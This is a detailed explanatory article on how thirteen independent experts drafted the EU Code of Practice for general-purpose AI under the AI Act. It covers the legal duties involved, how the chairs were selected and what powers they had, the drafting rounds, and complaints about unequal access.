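# The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

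## What the AI Act requires and why it left the details to a code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary text that sets out how companies can comply with European Union law on large, versatile AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Thirteen outside experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

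The code is based on the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications, and sorts them by how risky their uses are. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict conditions on others, such as ranking job applicants. A general-purpose model that can write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions has no single use to sort by, and the Act covers such models in a separate chapter.

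Several EU bodies share the work. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office, which ran the drafting of the Code, is part of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, passed the Act jointly with the Council, which represents the national governments. Parliament now follows the Act's application through a joint working group of two committees, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from its research service.

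### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become a component of many other products. This definition leaves a lot of room for argument, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that include a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that many operations. The guidelines are not binding, and there are exceptions both above and below the threshold. The Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the model or has it developed and puts it on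 the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based.

Providers of a smaller group of models have extra duties because those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it.

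The definition doesn't name specific dangers. A lawyer could argue that it covers large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and discrimination that one flawed model passes on to thousands of recruitment tools. Someone had to decide which of these a company must look for.

Deciding which models count is much more mechanical. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel, and it can change the threshold as technology advances.

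A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that the model does not belong in the category. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop when it notifies the provider of its decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the classification does not delay them.

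### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data;
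- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

The first two do not apply to models that are released under a free and open-source licence and have public weights and architecture, unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and these are the basis of the Safety and Security chapter. The quotations here come from *Article 55*, an online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Providers must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures,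 to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Article 55 does not give an engineer enough detail to work from. It has no list of tests and no rule on whether outsiders must run any of them. It sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back and no measure of adequate security. Yet a provider that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million. This combination of vague duties and large fines is most of the reason the Code exists, and it gave the people who wrote the Code most of their power.

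### Where the idea of a code came from

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Council and Parliament were still working on their positions. Both went on to propose rules for these models, but neither included a code of practice. The Council wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, once the Commission had adopted a further act to adapt them. Parliament wanted specific duties for "foundation models", as they were then called, and a regular dialogue between the AI Office and their developers.

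Codes entered the Act during the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text. No public record of those talks exists. The most likely source is a "non-paper", an informal document that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023. A Reuters story in the Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), quoted its central demand, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) presented the plan as an alternative to prescriptive obligations, with no sanctions at first. The three governments wanted the law to cover AI systems and their uses but not the underlying models. They wanted developers to publish technical data sheets with the results of bias studies and the model's intended uses, according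 to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

The link is inferred from timing and vocabulary, but the inference is fairly strong because nobody else is known to have proposed codes. The three governments had proposed codes in place of binding duties, but the final Act has binding duties, with fines, plus a code to spell them out.

A code could also be ready sooner than a standard. The EU usually fills in technical detail through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and adopt by consensus. That takes years, and the duties on general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August 2025, twelve months after the Act entered into force. The Act therefore lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". When the Code came out, the Commission had not yet requested a standard.

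### How Article 56 draws companies in

Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice, which must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For systemic risk, that includes identifying the types of risk and their sources, and setting out measures to assess and manage them in proportion to their severity and probability. This left the hardest question in the definition of systemic risk, which dangers count, to the Code.

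The AI Office may invite all providers and the national authorities to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society groups, academics, companies that build on the models and independent experts "may support the process". This wording gave developers a stronger claim to take part than their critics had. Although the Act lists independent experts among the supporters, the AI Office appointed such experts as chairs and had them write the text, a role the Act does not mention.

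Developers had strong reasons to take part. The Commission would use the finished code as its reference point for duties that applied to them anyway, and a company that stayed away would leave competitors and campaigners to argue over the text without it.

The code was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. Article 56 sets no penalty for missing that deadline, and the chairs missed it by almost ten weeks. But if no code was final by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could issue its own "common rules" through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member-state experts. The committee can reject a draft by qualified majority.

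If the Code failed, the Commission could impose common rules, which would have applied to every provider and given companies less say than they had over the Code. But the Act used the word "may", and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a legal analysis written during the drafting, stresses that the Commission had no obligation to step in. A developer that doubted the Commission would write the rules itself could therefore see some advantage in a failed code. It would still have faced Articles 53 and 55, and the fines, with no agreed account of how to comply. That would have been uncomfortable for a company with a large legal department and worse for one without.

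#### What a signature proves

Signing the Code does not settle whether a company complies with the law. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities start by assuming it complies, so far as the standard covers the duty in question. A code gives no such presumption. Providers may rely on it "to demonstrate compliance", but the Commission still judges each case. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* wrongly described adherence as a presumption of conformity. The 2026 law amending the Act, in the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, states expressly that codes do not grant one.

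Companies that sign benefit mostly from how the Commission treats them afterwards. In its *General FAQ* (2025) on signing, the European Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and says it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. It may also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. For the first year, to August 2026, it undertook not to treat incomplete implementation as a breach and to work with signatories in good faith. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and an updated Code binds only those who sign the update.

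The Act requires companies that don't sign the Code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission also expects them to report their measures and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information, and for access to test their models, throughout a model's life. This added scrutiny is probably the strongest reason to sign. Because non-signatories may have to explain where they depart from the Code, the chairs' choices also matter to companies that don't sign.

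*The AI Act's GPAI Code* sets out an argument against signing. Signatories make specific promises that an enforcer can check. A company might decide it is safer not to sign because it expects a small AI Office to first pursue signatories that fell short of their promises. Its rivals that signed would then face more scrutiny.

To address that problem, the Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the 2024 text shows. It was unclear whether this would have made the Code binding on all providers, much as the German state can extend a collective wage agreement to a whole industry, or only valid in every member state. The question is now moot because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, removed the power in July 2026. The reason given in its preamble is that codes have limited legal effect and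 do not strictly need such approval.

The Omnibus also changed who decides whether a code is adequate. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed this together, as they did for this Code. The Commission alone will decide on any later code, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The power to impose common rules remains in Article 56.

### Timeline, July 2024 to August 2026

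- 30 July 2024: the AI Office invites participants and opens a public consultation.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 30 September 2024: the drafting process opens with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people.
- 14 November 2024: first draft.
- 19 December 2024: second draft.
- 11 March 2025: third draft.
- 2 May 2025: the legal deadline passes without a final text.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the final Code.
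- 1 August 2025: the AI Office and the AI Board publish their adequacy assessments.
- 2 August 2025: the duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.
- 27 July 2026: the Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's power to enforce the duties, including through fines, begins.

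## How the chairs were chosen and what powers they had

### The move to an open call

Article 56 did not require the AI Office to have outsiders draft the Code, and in early July 2024 the Commission seemed to be planning a more closed process. Euractiv reported that it intended to rely on consultancy firms to draft the Code, according to TechCrunch's *EU calls for help with shaping rules for general purpose AIs*, and critics feared that this would favour the big AI companies. A group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs), including Brando Benifei, who had helped to draft the AI Act, protested in a letter. They understood that the Commission would "initially involve only interested providers" of the models, and they warned that companies which already dominated the market would then define good practice "on their own terms", according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia,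 businesses* (2024). They wanted civil society and academics to be involved too.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that participation would be based on an open call, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU’s AI Office to make open call for help* (2024). The AI Office published the call on 30 July. It is hard to know how much the plan changed, because the only evidence for the earlier version is what a news outlet and some worried MEPs had heard. Consultancies still got a contract to support the process, but not to write the text.

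The AI Office also had a precedent in the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of promises by online platforms, according to *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024). Kai Zenner ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss and had worked on the negotiations over the Act, and Cornelia Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati. Many auditors of the disinformation code's first version, from 2018, thought the companies had promised the minimum. After a stern review, the Commission pushed the companies to do better, brought in civil society groups, and "strong-armed" the participants into appointing an independent academic as chair.

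Zenner and Kutterer also credit Breton with suggesting codes for general-purpose models during the negotiations on the Act. Zenner was close enough to the talks for this to count as evidence. The non-paper from France, Germany and Italy therefore seems to have been only one source of the idea, and possibly not the main one.

### The selection criteria

Candidates for chair had 26 days, until 25 August, to submit a CV and a declaration of interests. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* listed expertise, ability to do the job, and independence as the criteria. Candidates could show expertise in the subject of any working group through publications, academic posts or professional experience. For ability, the AI Office looked for people who had done similar work, such as moderating large discussions or summarising comments from many parties, and who could work on the Code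 every week from September 2024 to April 2025.

The independence criterion had the strictest wording. Chairs could have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their impartiality, and they had to commit to acting in the public interest. The AI Office could publish their declarations of interests but did not promise to. The criteria did not mention past employment at an AI company, and one of the vice-chairs chosen had worked at DeepMind.

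Experts could apply regardless of nationality or residence. Companies that wanted to take part in the drafting had to show existing or planned operations in the EU, and campaign groups had to be present there. Experts took part as individuals and did not represent their employers. The Commission mentioned geographical and gender balance only when it announced the names of those chosen, saying it had aimed for both.

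The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs itself. The call gave neither Parliament nor the member states a say in the choice, although the AI Office promised to involve the member states closely in the drafting. Zenner and Kutterer had expected eight chairs and vice-chairs, with perhaps a ninth to coordinate them, to be named by mid-September. The Commission announced 13 names on 30 September, the day of the opening plenary.

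### The thirteen experts

The list below follows the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which gives a country for each person.

| Working group | Post | Name | Affiliation in September 2024 | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Co-chair (transparency) | Nuria Oliver | ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Spain |
| | Co-chair (copyright) | Alexander Peukert | Goethe University Frankfurt | Germany |
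| | Vice-chair (transparency) | Rishi Bommasani | Stanford University | US |
| | Vice-chair (copyright) | Céline Castets-Renard | University of Ottawa | France |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Chair | Matthias Samwald | Medical University of Vienna | Austria |
| | Vice-chair | Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Italy |
| | Vice-chair | Alexander Zacherl | Independent systems designer | Germany |
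| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; Mila | Canada |
| | Vice-chair | Daniel Privitera | KIRA Center, Berlin | Italy and Germany |
| | Vice-chair | Nitarshan Rajkumar | University of Cambridge | Canada |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Chair | Marietje Schaake | Stanford University | Netherlands |
| | Vice-chair | Markus Anderljung | Center for a New American Security | Sweden |
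| | Vice-chair | Anka Reuel | Stanford University | Germany |

Ten of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs came from EU countries, but eight worked at institutions outside the EU, three of them at Stanford. Five were women. Only the two in charge of copyright were lawyers, so the nine who led the working groups on systemic risk had to turn fairly abstract legislation into detailed rules without a lawyer among them, though they could ask the AI Office for legal advice.

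Those nine mostly came from research on AI and its governance. Samwald, who chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks, studied how AI could speed up science and medicine, and how to make such systems safe and reliable. His vice-chairs had worked more directly on the most advanced models. Zacherl had helped the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set up its technical research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems. Before that, he had worked at DeepMind on simulations for training several AI agents together. Ziosi was researching standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. She had worked on algorithmic bias during her doctorate, and had also founded a non-profit called AI for People.

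Bengio was the best known of the chairs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. He also chaired the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence by 75 experts, backed by 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Privitera, one of his two vice-chairs on the Code, was the report's lead writer, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel. Rajkumar, the other vice-chair, had co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute while advising the British technology secretary, and had earlier done research at Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded.

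Schaake had been an MEP from 2009 to 2019, working on trade, foreign affairs and technology, and had written *The Tech Coup*, a book on the power of technology companies. She also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. Anderljung worked on AI regulation and on "compute governance", which means overseeing AI through the computing power it needs. He had been deputy director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and had been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office. Reuel was a doctoral student at Stanford who studied technical tools for governing AI.

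The group's members therefore knew each other's field well, and some had already worked together. At least five of the nine had worked on the safety of advanced models in an official or quasi-official role. The group had less background in discrimination or fundamental rights, with Ziosi's earlier work the clearest exception. These backgrounds probably affected which dangers seemed most pressing to them, but their influence can't be separated from that of the Act's wording, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

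### Pay, secrecy and the missing coordinator

The chairs were unpaid, though a contractor provided logistical help. The AI Office had told them to expect weekly work and some "intensive working periods" until April 2025, but the work lasted until July. Unpaid work on this scale suits people whose university or non-profit keeps paying their salary, which may help explain why nearly all of the 13 came from one or the other. Being unpaid also meant that no chair depended on the Commission for income.

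Every chair also had to sign a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting for five years after publication, until 10 July 2030, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. The Commission expects a review of the Code at least every two years, so there should have been two by then. Until that date, the chairs need the AI Office's permission to discuss any influence the office itself had on the text, which is awkward for anyone trying to work out who shaped it.

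The call had also included a chair with "a central coordination role", who would keep the working groups consistent and merge their drafts. The AI Office never filled this post, and without a coordinator the groups' work diverged. Transparency and copyright began in one working group but became separate chapters with different styles. The copyright chapter reads like the work of law professors, while the transparency chapter is built around a form for companies to fill in.

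The three groups on systemic risk, by contrast, merged their work into the Safety and Security chapter. That made sense because Article 55 does not separate assessing a risk from reducing it or from the company's internal governance. But nobody was responsible for combining the Code's three chapters into one document, and the Commission published them as "separately authored" texts. This made it easier for a company to sign one chapter without the others.

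### What the chairs could decide

On paper, the chairs had a modest role. The European AI Office described their main task as synthesising submissions, moderating discussions and delivering good drafts on time. The final Code was supposed to reflect participants' submissions "as far as possible", while also offering "a convincing implementation of the legal framework". The second condition gave the chairs considerable discretion, because they had grounds to leave out a popular proposal if they thought it fell short of what the Act required.

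The chairs also did not have to win a vote. The AI Office asked the participants to look for common ground but did not require them to agree on the text. The chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and in some places they did. In August 2024, Zenner and Kutterer had called the future chairs the "de facto pen holders" and predicted that they would have a lot of influence.

One example is the removal of the key performance indicators, measurable targets that would have let outsiders check whether a company was keeping a promise. The AI Office had asked for them "as appropriate" in its call, and the second draft had them throughout. In March 2025 the chairs took them all out. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has stronger reporting commitments instead, and includes a plain warning that participants should not expect the indicators to return. It also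 has an appendix in which the chairs make recommendations to the AI Office, which had appointed them.

The chairs published all three drafts in their own names, and their names are on the front pages of the final chapters. When the text was ready, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced that the Commission had "received" a tool "developed by 13 independent experts". This was accurate about who wrote the text. It was also convenient for the Commission, which could present the result as expert work and keep some distance from the more controversial parts. The announcement does not show how far the AI Office steered the chairs behind the scenes.

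### What they could not decide

The AI Office kept some matters under its own control. It wrote the template for the training-data summary, which every provider has to fill in whether or not it signs the Code, and only consulted participants on the template. Working Group 2 was also meant to base its list of systemic risks on a proposal from the AI Office. The AI Office decided who was eligible to take part.

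The chairs could not give their text legal force, which required the adequacy assessment and the companies' signatures. They could therefore overrule most civil society groups, or most smaller companies, and still have a working Code. But they could not overrule all the large developers at once, because a Code that none of them signed would have had little use.

This limit probably shaped the drafts well before anyone was asked to sign. Within about three weeks of the final text's publication, the AI Office and the AI Board had endorsed it and most of the leading developers had agreed to sign. That is very little time for such large organisations to decide on a long technical document, so they must have known roughly what was coming, and the chairs must have known roughly what these organisations would accept.

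### How the EU usually gets such rules written

No other EU rule-making short of legislation had put outside experts in charge of the drafting in quite this way. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, both provide for codes of conduct, but companies or their associations write those codes, sometimes with hired consultants. The industry keeps control of the text and takes responsibility for it. An authority may then approve the code or push for a stronger one, as the Commission did with disinformation, but it starts from a text the companies were already willing to accept.

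As CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the harmonised standards on which the Act otherwise relies come from European standards bodies such as CEN. Each working group there has a "convenor", who prepares drafts much as the chairs did but has to reach consensus. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but it does rule out sustained opposition from any important interest on a point of substance. Companies are strong in these bodies, partly because they can afford to send engineers to years of meetings.

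A large developer that disliked a rule could therefore have kept it out of the draft of an industry code, or held up a standards committee's text until the wording changed. With the Code of Practice, it could argue with the chairs, privately as well as in the plenary, and at the end it could refuse to sign. Refusal is a serious threat when several companies make it together, but a company has to refuse a whole chapter, and it still has to satisfy the Commission by some other means.

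The new method makes accountability harder to trace. A standards body answers for its standards and an industry association for its code. Nobody elected the 13 experts or can vote them out, and they can't discuss their reasons in any detail until 2030. The institutions that could answer for the Code endorsed it but did not write it. The AI Office evidently thought the method worked, because it used essentially the same one for the next code under the Act, on labelling AI-generated content.

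### Objections to the choice of people

In late September 2024, before the Commission had named the chairs, three MEPs from different parties, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked how it was selecting them and how they could produce an adequate Code in so little time. *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (Kroet) reported that the Commission had not answered by the day it announced the appointments. *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process. Breton had resigned in September. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja Hahn* lists a question on the appointment of the chairs and vice-chairs under the date 5 December, three weeks after the first draft came out.

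The MEPs were also worried about international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. They seem to have feared that the group would have too little of it. If so, the final list largely addressed their concern. Zenner, who worked for Voss, and Kutterer had already argued for a mix of EU and international experts. They wanted strong EU representation, but pointed out that many leading AI safety experts were based elsewhere, and thought that well-known international names would make it easier for companies outside the EU to accept the Code.

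In June 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The complaint concerned the Commission's contractors, not the chairs. Kroet (2025) sets out the groups' case in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone was helping to introduce Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender had ruled out contractors with conflicting interests that might affect their work.

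The complaint still has some bearing on the chairs, because the AI Office had foreseen that contractors might consolidate participants' comments. If they did, firms with a commercial stake in AI handled some of the material the chairs worked from. That would be a reason to examine how the comments were processed, but it is not evidence against the chairs, who had to meet a stricter test of independence and declare their interests.

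Industry critics mostly objected to the text of the Code. One of their papers, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a document in the German parliament's lobby register, also criticises the drafters, describing the working groups as "led by members of civil society". This is misleading, because nine of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs were at universities and only a few worked for non-profits or think tanks. The paper mainly argues that the Code was too prescriptive. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes wider criticism of the process, which concerned the access that US technology companies enjoyed, the speed of the drafting and the technical knowledge needed to follow it.

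It is a little surprising that no substantial public objection to any of the 13 as individuals has emerged, even over ties to AI safety organisations. A company that thought the Code paid too much attention to extreme risks could have pointed to the overlap between the chairs, the UK AI Safety Institute and Bengio's international report. The objection would not have been very strong, because few people both know how to test the most advanced models and have no financial interest in them, and many of those few had worked for the institute or on the report.

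## How comments became text

Before the chairs wrote anything, the AI Office asked the public what the Code should contain. It opened a consultation on 30 July 2024, the same day as its call for participants. The AI Office chose the questions, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment and reduction of systemic risks, and how to review and monitor the Code. The consultation closed on 18 September with 427 replies, and the opening plenary met twelve days later.

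On 23 October the chairs held the first provider workshop, a closed meeting with the companies that develop general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They published the first draft three weeks later, drawing on the workshop and the consultation. The published calendar shows that the other participants had met the chairs only once by then, at the opening plenary. Companies could therefore discuss the Code with its drafters before there was a draft, while the other participants had given their views through a questionnaire.

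### One round, from draft to draft

The AI Office planned three rounds of drafting. One ran from the first draft, on 14 November, to the second, on 19 December.

Participants had two weeks to send written comments through an online platform, and they made 354 submissions. The four working groups met in the week of 18 November, so some participants may have had only four days with the text before their meeting. At these meetings they could give spoken feedback, ask the chairs questions, and answer the chairs' questions in interactive polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The discussions were then summarised for the plenary, which included all participants.

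Providers took part in all of this and also had their own workshop, where they gave feedback directly to the chairs. The Commission promised to share the minutes with every participant. The chairs also presented the draft to member state representatives on 27 November and 10 December, and to Parliament's working group on the AI Act on 11 December.

After the comments closed, the chairs had about three weeks to read them and redraft. The AI Office worked with them throughout to keep the text consistent and gave them legal advice, sometimes with other Commission departments such as its copyright unit. The chairs did not always write what the Commission wanted. The 13 chairs were spread over Europe and North America, so they held nearly all their meetings online, often at short notice.

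The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the principles the chairs followed in drafting, and these give some idea of which comments could succeed. A measure had to be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose, necessary for it, and not excessively burdensome. A company could use this test to attack a rule it disliked, but safety campaigners could also cite the principle, because it called for stricter measures where risks were higher or where severe harm was possible and its likelihood uncertain. The chairs also wanted simpler ways for small companies to comply, and they wanted the Code to recognise less burdensome methods that a provider could show were at least as safe.

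These principles don't show what happened to any particular comment. The chairs summarised their main changes but did not publish a reply to each submission, and their confidentiality declarations now stop them from explaining more.

#### Later rounds

In the second round, written comments were due on Wednesday, 15 January 2025, the same week the working groups met. The group on technical risk mitigation met on Monday, transparency on Tuesday and risk assessment on Wednesday. Governance met on Thursday and copyright on Friday, so participants in those two groups had to submit their comments before they could discuss the draft with the chairs. The AI Office avoided this in the third round, when the deadline of 30 March fell two days after the summary plenary.

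The chairs took longer to produce each new version, needing about three weeks after the first comment deadline, almost eight weeks after the second, and more than 14 weeks after the third. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March. Participants had 19 days to comment on it, compared with 27 days over Christmas for the second draft.

The gap between the third draft of 11 March and the final text of 10 July matters most for anyone tracing who influenced the Code. Some meetings and exchanges continued after March, but the chairs published no fourth draft. The public could compare the two texts to see what had changed, but could not comment on the later wording before it was final.

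### Four versions of the Code

| Version | Date | Form | Deadline for written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | One document, 36 pages | Two weeks after publication |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | One document, 66 pages | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents | 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters | None |

The first draft had an introduction, a part for all general-purpose models, a list of systemic risks, and a part on what providers of the riskiest models should do about those risks. It was organised into "measures" and "sub-measures". The second draft was nearly twice as long and had a new structure of commitments (the promises a signatory makes), measures (the concrete steps that fulfil them), and key performance indicators, which the chairs later dropped.

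Unusually, the second draft also contained a box written by the AI Office. In it, the Office pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that the chairs' discussion of the concept might belong in the Office's own guidelines. The Office and the chairs evidently had not settled who should interpret the Act on this point, and they let participants see that.

For the third draft, the chairs put all the commitments in one document and the detail in three others, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Two of the 18 commitments applied to every provider, and the other 16 only to providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The safety and security document alone had 61 pages, almost as many as the whole second draft. The chairs added an executive summary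 and an interactive website to make the draft easier to follow, but said that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. In July the Commission published the three subject chapters without a separate document for the commitments.

#### How three working groups wrote one chapter

Dividing systemic risk between three working groups did not suit how developers work. If a company tests whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, the result depends partly on the safeguards in place, so assessing the risk means assessing the safeguards. The company then needs a rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and someone with the authority to apply it. Three separate texts would have covered this one decision and could easily have contradicted each other.

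The three groups merged their work in stages. The first draft kept the list of risks apart from the measures, but the second combined them in a single section. In the third draft, companies' first safety commitment is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework. This document covers the subjects of all three groups by setting out how a company will assess risks, reduce them technically, and govern them internally. Another commitment requires companies to consider how effective and robust their safeguards are when analysing risk. The groups kept meeting separately even after merging their texts.

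### How many people took part

The Commission usually gives the number of participants as about 1,000. Its web page on the process has both "nearly 1000" and "more than 1000". Its announcements of the second and third drafts give around 1,000, a count that includes member state representatives and outside observers. *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a July notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, gives "over 1,000". Some of this variation is probably rounding, and some depends on whether the count includes observers.

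Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting with the German group LobbyControl. Its report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, gives different figures. Over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The larger number is probably a count of people, including academics who joined as individuals, and the smaller one a count of organisations. The Commission keeps separate lists of the two, and it described its 1,000 or so participants as the *eligible* respondents to its call, which suggests that the Office did not turn away more than half of the applicants. The Commission has not said whether it rejected anyone.

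The Commission reports on its web page that the first consultation received "more than 430" replies, while the chairs give 427. The chairs' figure is probably right, because it matches the number of documents in the Commission's files.

Those files came to light through AsktheEU, a website where people can request documents from EU institutions and publish the correspondence. In December 2025 a researcher asked for records of who had taken part and what they had submitted. The list of relevant files, as the researcher repeated it back to the Commission, had roughly 1,400 documents, including 354 feedback forms on the first draft. The second draft received 229 general forms and 150 for the working group on risk assessment, and the third received 158 and 107.

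The second-draft forms add up to 379, although the chairs reported 336 submissions. Some participants probably filled in both forms, so the chairs may have counted respondents. On either count, only about a third of the participants commented in writing on each of the first two drafts. The number of forms of each kind then fell by about 30% between the second draft and the third. People may have been tired, satisfied, or short of time, since the third draft was more complicated and the deadline tighter, but the figures can't show which.

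In February 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the researcher's request to 15 documents. The researcher objected that this was too few for serious research, and the Commission later sent 17 attachments in three batches. Without most of the submissions, outsiders can't check how often comments led to changes, or whose comments did so most often.

### The dispute over access

Both sides complained that the process favoured the other. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google said that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true by number of organisations. The 15 US companies invited to the provider workshops made up nearly half the invitation list, so there were probably a little over 30 providers among almost 400 organisations.

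Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the important issue was how much access each group had. The provider workshops were open to Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and some European developers, such as the French company Mistral. About 350 other organisations could not attend, including rights groups, authors' associations, academics and many European businesses.

Those organisations took part in working group meetings and plenaries. According to the investigation, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though some participants told the investigators that it sometimes avoided controversial questions. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said that there was no chat function and that participants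 could not unmute themselves and could respond to a speaker only with emojis.

This is compatible with the Commission's account that participants could give spoken feedback. The Office offered speaking slots, but only to a few people, and according to the investigation the deadline to apply sometimes passed before participants had received the document under discussion. Voting on questions also favours concerns that many people share. That is sensible in a meeting of hundreds, but it works badly for someone with a technical objection to one measure, who may be the only person there to have noticed the problem.

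Other complaints were about access to information. The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops, but the investigators' sources said participants never received them. Minutes of five workshops of some kind do exist, since the AsktheEU correspondence lists them. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies.

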